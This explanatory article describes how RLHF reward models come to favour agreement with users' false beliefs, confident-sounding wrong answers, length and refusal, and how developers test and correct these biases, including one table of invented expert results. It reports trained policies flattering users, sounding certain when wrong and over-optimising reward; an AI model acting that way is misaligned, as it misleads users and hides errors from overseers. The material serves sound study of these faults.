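$$\pi(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{start}}(y)\, e^{\beta r(y)}}{Z}$$

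Here $\pi_{\text{start}}(y)$ is the probability that the starting model writes the response $y$, $r(y)$ is the score of that response, and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to one. The optimisation pressure, $\beta$, is one divided by the weight on the penalty.

Suppose 40% of the starting model's responses agree with a user's false belief and 60% correct it. Raters prefer agreement 60% of the time, so under the Bradley-Terry formula an agreeing response scores 0.41 points higher. To keep the example simple, all agreeing responses score alike, and so do all corrections. A gap of 0.41 corresponds to odds of 1.5 to 1, and training raises those odds to the power $\beta$. At $\beta = 5$, each agreeing response gains a factor of $1.5^5$, or about 7.6, over each correction. The share of responses that agree becomes

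$$\frac{0.4 \times 7.6}{0.4 \times 7.6 + 0.6} \approx 0.84$$

| Optimisation pressure ($\beta$) | Responses that agree with the false belief |
|---|---|
| 0 | 40% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 60% |
| 5 | 84% |
| 10 | 97% |

Four raters in ten preferred the correction, but at high pressure the policy hardly ever gives it. Training rewards the policy for high scores, not for preserving the raters' split. The penalty weight of 0.001 that Bai and colleagues used corresponds to a $\beta$ of 1,000, at which practically every response would agree. Real training usually stops well short of this ideal solution, so the formula predicts the direction of the change better than its size.

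The result also depends on the starting model. If only 1% of its responses agreed with the false belief, the same training at $\beta = 5$ would raise that share to 7%.

Average scores can mislead when responses of the same kind score differently, as they usually do. Suppose every correction scores 1, while 95% of agreeing responses score 0 and the other 5%, which are unusually warm and fluent, score 3. Corrections then average 1 and agreeing responses average 0.15. At $\beta = 1$, agreement falls from 40% to 32%. At $\beta = 2$ it rises to 66%, and at $\beta = 5$ it exceeds 99%, because the policy writes little except the few responses that score 3. Shapira and colleagues prove the general rule: a trait becomes more common if the average of $e^{\beta r}$ is higher among responses that have it than among those that do not. This amounts to comparing average scores when $\beta$ is small, but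 when $\beta$ is large the result depends on the highest scores.

Keeping only the highest-scoring of $N$ responses, known as best-of-N selection, has a similar effect. It multiplies a response's probability by $N U^{N-1}$, where $U$ is the fraction of the starting model's responses that score no higher. With 16 candidates, a response that beats 99% of the others becomes about 14 times as likely, and one that beats half of them becomes about 2,000 times less likely.

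Counting labels is a poor substitute for comparing scores, because raters can choose agreement more often even when it scores lower on average. Suppose nine-tenths of agreeing responses beat corrections 60% of the time, and the remaining tenth are so bad that they lose 99% of the time. Raters then choose agreement in 54% of comparisons, yet agreeing responses score 0.09 points lower on average than corrections, because the very low scores of the worst tenth more than offset the small advantage of the rest.

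### Writing matched responses

To test how a reward model responds to a trait, a developer needs responses that differ in that trait and, as far as possible, in nothing else. Sorting existing responses into two groups by that trait does not achieve this. If the negative responses in a dataset also contain more typing errors, a reward model that penalizes typing errors will seem to penalize negativity.

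*RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) therefore uses a language model to rewrite each response, instructing it to change only the trait. But the model makes other changes too. GPT-4o, for instance, nearly always corrected typing errors, whatever it was asked to change. To correct for this, *RATE* has the model rewrite the rewrite to restore the original trait, and then compares the two rewrites.

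Suppose an agreeing response with a typo scores 2.0. The rewriter turns it into a correction and fixes the typo, and the result scores 2.1. The rewriter then turns that version back into agreement, still without the typo, and it scores 2.5. Comparing the original with the first rewrite suggests that the reward model slightly favours correction, but comparing the two rewrites shows that it favours agreement by 0.4 points.

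This works if the rewriter makes the same side changes in both directions, and if those changes affect the score separately from the trait. Testing for agreement may break the first condition, because correcting someone usually takes more explanation than agreeing with them. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) examined 14,375 responses to Reddit posts in which other users had judged the poster to be at fault. Responses that endorsed the poster were about 125 characters shorter than the rest, after adjusting for the model and the post. A developer who tests for agreement should therefore also match the lengths, and have someone read a sample of the pairs to check that only the intended trait has changed.

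The developer then scores the responses and compares the two groups' averages, their highest scores, and the average of $e^{\beta r}$ at several values of $\beta$. Writing many responses of each kind for every prompt helps, because a single pair gives no information about the extremes.

### Testing for agreement with false beliefs

Shapira and colleagues ran this kind of test on factual questions that Sharma and colleagues had adapted to study sycophancy. In some prompts, the user suggests a wrong answer. For example, the user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise and adds, "I think the answer is Yes, but I'm really not sure." In other prompts, the user challenges the assistant's earlier answer with "Are you sure?"

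For each prompt, the researchers generated 64 responses under instructions to support the user and 64 under instructions to be accurate. They scored all 128 with three public reward models trained on human comparisons. On roughly 30% to 40% of prompts, the supportive responses had the higher average score. The share was similar for all three models, although the largest had more than ten times as many parameters as the smallest.

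They then checked whether these scores predicted the effect of selecting answers with a reward model. A different language model answered the prompts, and the reward model picked the best of $N$ answers. Increasing $N$ produced more agreement with the user's mistake where the reward model had favoured agreement, and less where it had favoured correction. The same language model also agreed with users' mistakes more often after reinforcement learning than before it.

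The prediction about selection is the strongest part of this evidence, because the test responses came from other models. The 30% to 40% figure is less certain. The two sets of instructions could have changed the tone and length of the responses, which the researchers did not control. At least one prompt, which asked for the assistant's favourite colour, had no right answer. With 64 responses of each kind, an average gap smaller than about a third of the scores' standard deviation could be due to chance. The experiment did not measure any rater's choices, so the link from raters' bias to the scores depends on the mathematics.

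A reward model might favour a false answer because it cannot identify the true one. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) ruled this out by keeping only questions on which the reward model scored the right answer highest when the user gave no opinion. They then added a right or wrong suggestion from the user.

| Reward model | Favoured agreement when the user was wrong | Favoured agreement when the user was right |
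|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | 63% | 60% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43% | 84% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 24% | 96% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58% | 99.6% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 31% | 89% |

A perfect reward model would have 0% in the middle column and 100% in the last. A developer needs both numbers, because a reward model that always contradicted the user would look perfect in a test where the user was always wrong. The AllenAI model's 99.6% in the last column would look excellent on its own, but the model also has 58% in the middle column.

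### Length, confidence and refusal

The same approach works for other traits, as long as someone first decides how an accurate reward model should rank the responses.

Fein and colleagues tested for length bias on school mathematics problems by comparing a wrong answer with two right ones, one concise and one padded to more than twice the length. A reward model should prefer each right answer to the wrong one equally often. The old DeBERTa model preferred the right answer more often when it was long. Several newer models, whose developers had tried to remove the preference for length, were more likely to reject a right answer if it was long, a fault that a test only for a preference for long answers would have missed.

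To test how confidence affects scores, the researchers put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of some answers. Ideally, a reward model would rank a direct right answer first, followed by a hedged right answer, a hedged wrong answer and a direct wrong answer. All five reward models scored wrong answers higher without the hedge. When only the right answer was hedged, they scored it above a wrong answer 22.6% less often on average. A policy trained on such scores would learn to sound certain whether or not it was right.

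Testing for needless refusal requires harmless requests as well as harmful ones. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) built each safety item from one response that does not comply and three that do, so a reward model that always favoured refusal could score well on these items. According to *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024), the original RewardBench included some requests that a model should refuse and some it should not.

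The set should also include responses other than full answers and flat refusals. In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) wrote five responses to each request: a full answer, a partial answer with general information, an offer of something related, an explained refusal and a bare refusal. They presented each request with a harmless motive and with a harmful one, and had five public reward models and GPT-4o score the responses. For requests that looked innocent, most reward models correctly favoured answering when the motive was harmless and refusing when it was harmful. For requests that looked dangerous but could be harmless in context, the reward models disagreed, and two ranked the full answer first whatever the motive.

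Of the four alternatives to a full answer, the 480 people in the study liked partial answers best, but the reward models often gave partial answers the lowest score. The participants also preferred full answers when the motive was harmful, so their ratings could not be used as the standard for correct answers. A developer has to decide from a written policy which requests should get a full answer.

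### Why the crowd cannot supply the answer key

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) compared reward models' preferences with the majority preference of three people on matched pairs of responses. The pairs tested five traits: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. The models disagreed with the majority on about 40% of pairs overall, and on more than half of the pairs for jargon and vagueness.

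These disagreements show how a reward model can exaggerate a slight pattern in its training data. In a sample of that data, when only one of two responses contained jargon, people had chosen it 54.4% of the time, which corresponds to a score gap of 0.18. But across the five traits, the models tended to favor the trait on the matched pairs, whereas people leaned slightly against it.

However, the comparison cannot detect a mistake that the people in the study share. The reward models favoured flattering responses about as often as people did, so they score well on this measure. A test for shared mistakes therefore needs answers from experts or reliable sources, with the crowd's view recorded separately. If the crowd and the reward model both differ from the experts, the mistake probably came from the labels. If only the reward model differs, the mistake may have come from how the model generalised.

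### Penalising agreement

Once a test has found a preference for agreeing with false beliefs, the developer can subtract a penalty during training. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest change to the trained policy that stops agreement from rising above its starting level. For prompts that contain a false belief, the corrected reward is

$$r_{\text{corrected}} = r - cA, \qquad c = \max\left\{0,\ \frac{1}{\beta}\ln\frac{m_{\text{agree}}}{m_{\text{correct}}}\right\}$$

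where $A$ is 1 if the response agrees with the belief and 0 if it does not, and each $m$ is the average of $e^{\beta r}$ for that kind of response. In the first example, $c$ is 0.41, which cancels the raters' bias and keeps agreement at 40%. In the example with a few very high scorers, no penalty is needed at $\beta = 1$, but at $\beta = 5$ it has to be 1.40. A developer who increases the optimisation pressure therefore has to recalculate the penalty. Setting one for every prompt would be impractical, so the researchers also describe a single penalty that holds agreement steady on average.

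The penalty depends on a detector that identifies responses endorsing a false belief. Suppose the detector misses one agreeing response in ten, always the same subtle kind. At $\beta = 5$, training increases that kind from 4% of all responses to 24%, and total agreement rises to 53% despite the penalty. Such misses are likely because users often imply a belief through the way they frame a question, and a response can endorse it just by accepting the framing. If the penalty also applies to agreement with true beliefs, the policy will learn to contradict users who are right.

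Shapira and colleagues did not train a model with their penalty, but they cite experiments by Papadatos and Freedman in which subtracting an agreement signal reduced sycophancy under best-of-N selection. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) describes a reward built from separate, named criteria. The weight on sycophancy was positive, even though the AI-generated preferences behind it followed a constitution that discourages sycophancy. Replacing this weight with a penalty made the results less sensitive to users' stated opinions.

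Fein and colleagues tried a different correction, which removes the part of a reward model's internal representation that distinguishes one trait. It reduced the length and hedging biases with little loss of general accuracy. It failed for agreement because it could not reduce agreement with users who were wrong without causing other problems or also reducing agreement with users who were right.

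### Do people favour agreement more when they wrote the prompt?

Shapira and colleagues suggest that some of the bias comes from raters who share the user's misconception. If so, it should be strongest when people label answers to their own prompts, since the person who holds the false belief then also judges the answers. They call this a conjecture and have not tested it.

The existing evidence is mixed. In the Meta study of agreement, raters preferred agreement with invalid claims far more strongly on Chatbot Arena, where users judge answers to their own questions, than in Anthropic's data. But Anthropic's crowd workers also wrote their own prompts. To test the conjecture, a developer could have each pair of answers labelled by the person who wrote the prompt and by someone else with similar knowledge, then compare their choices on prompts that contain a false belief. If prompt writers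 chose agreement 65% of the time and the others 55%, the score gaps would be 0.62 and 0.20, and training would enlarge the difference.

### When removing one bias creates another

A correction can fix the trait it targets and still make the policy worse. Lamparth and colleagues trained a small Llama model with a modern reward model and subtracted points for length. With the strongest penalty, the average response shrank from 204 to 170 tokens, but the policy's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84 and its accuracy on open-ended trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%. Its accuracy on a multiple-choice test did not change, so a developer who checked only that test would have missed these problems. Training without the penalty did not change confidence or trivia accuracy.

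One likely reason is that hedging makes answers longer, so the penalty discouraged phrases like "I'm not sure, but", and reward models already favour answers without such phrases. Lamparth and colleagues call this bias substitution.

They also prove that no score on a fixed set of responses can distinguish a successful correction from one that moved the bias elsewhere or overshot, even if the true quality of every response in the set is known. The trained policy writes different responses from those in the set, and the correction may behave differently on them. In one check, a published length correction reduced the overall correlation between length and score from 0.316 to 0.037. But after the correction, four newer reward models penalised length among answers to the same prompt, which is where selection happens. For three of them, this penalty was stronger than the model's original bias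 for or against length.

*BiasReducer* (2026) adjusts the last layer of a reward model and reports gains of 7 to 18 percentage points on three tests. Bharadwaj and colleagues retrained reward models on extra pairs that marked the inflated response as worse, which reduced disagreement with people from 39.4% to 32.5%. These results are useful, but a developer still has to check how the corrected scores change a policy's behavior. Lamparth and colleagues recommend running best-of-N selection or a short training run with at least two different starting models, and measuring length, confidence, sycophancy and correctness before and after. None of the 30 published corrections they reviewed came with all the evidence needed to show that it had worked.

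Rankings of reward models have the same weakness. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* found that, among top reward models, higher scores on the original RewardBench correlated with worse results after training. Malik and colleagues found that a high-scoring reward model can train a policy badly if the two come from different model families.

### Finding the point where more training does harm

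Over-optimisation happens when a policy's reward keeps rising while the true quality of its responses falls. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), the classic experiment, used one reward model in place of human judges and called its scores the "gold" reward. A second reward model was trained on the first one's judgments, and a policy was trained to maximise the second model's scores. As the policy moved away from its starting point, the gold reward rose and then fell.

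For reinforcement learning, the gold score followed the curve

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b \ln d), \qquad d = \sqrt{D_{\text{KL}}}$$

where $D_{\text{KL}}$ is the divergence from the starting model, and $a$ and $b$ depend on the size of the reward model and its training data. With $a = 1$ and $b = 0.4$, quality peaks at a divergence of about 20 and is back where it started at about 148. The penalty for divergence produced no measurable improvement in the gold score at a given divergence. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found a similar curve in methods that train on preference pairs without a separate reward model, and a correction for length did not cure it.

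The models in the 2022 experiment are long out of date, but the curve is still a reason to look for a peak. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) treats the experiment as the closest forerunner of its own work. Outside the laboratory, a developer has no gold score, and another reward model trained on the same raters' labels would share the raters' mistakes. An AI judge is also a poor substitute, because the ones that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested preferred flattering responses about 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people.

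Independent experts can reveal the turning point by judging a sample of answers. The developer saves copies of the policy during training and has each copy answer the same prompts, held out from training. The experts compare each answer with the starting model's answer, without knowing which is which or seeing any scores. The invented results below show what to look for.

| Divergence from the starting model | Average reward-model score | Experts prefer the new answer, all prompts | Experts prefer the new answer, prompts with a false belief |
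|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 5 | 0.8 | 60% | 53% |
| 20 | 1.6 | 67% | 44% |
| 60 | 2.3 | 62% | 33% |
| 150 | 2.9 | 51% | 21% |

Overall quality peaks at a divergence of about 20, but by then the policy has already become worse on prompts that contain a false belief. The reward-model score does not reveal either decline. The developer should therefore include enough false-belief prompts to measure quality on them separately, and may need to fix the reward model instead of just stopping training earlier.

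With 200 prompts, a 60% preference has a margin of error of about seven points, so the experts can locate the peak only roughly. Comparing neighbouring copies of the policy directly gives a clearer answer than comparing each with the starting model. After choosing a copy, the developer should check it on new prompts, because the best result out of several is probably partly luck.

### Mistakes nobody thought to test

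Matched responses can show only how a reward model reacts to traits that someone decided to vary. Fein and colleagues found that reward models also respond to how closely a text resembles the style of particular language models, which few developers would have suspected. The correlation averaged only about 0.1 but reached 0.2 to 0.4 for some models.

Software can suggest traits to test. *UNMASK* (2026) searched the RewardBench 2 data for surface features that predict which response is better, and found length and formatting without being told to look for them. In one part of the data, none of its 95 candidate features was significant, which could mean either that the data had no such patterns or that it had some the method could not express. *RewardExplainer* (2026) identified six possible biases in reward models and used them to create new training pairs, which improved the models more than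 the same amount of ordinary data did.

A developer can also search without a list by using Shapira and colleagues' rule that a trait will spread if it is more common in the highest-scoring responses than in responses overall. The developer generates 64 responses to each of a few hundred prompts. For each prompt, experts receive the highest-scoring response and a randomly chosen one, in random order. They note every difference they see and check the facts in both. If the top responses more often cite nonexistent studies or leave out a drug's side effects, the developer has found a trait to test with matched responses.

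This search misses behaviour that the starting model almost never shows in 64 tries but that longer training could still produce. It also depends on what the experts know. If they hold the same false belief as the raters, they will mark the wrong answer as right, and no test that uses their answers will detect the mistake.
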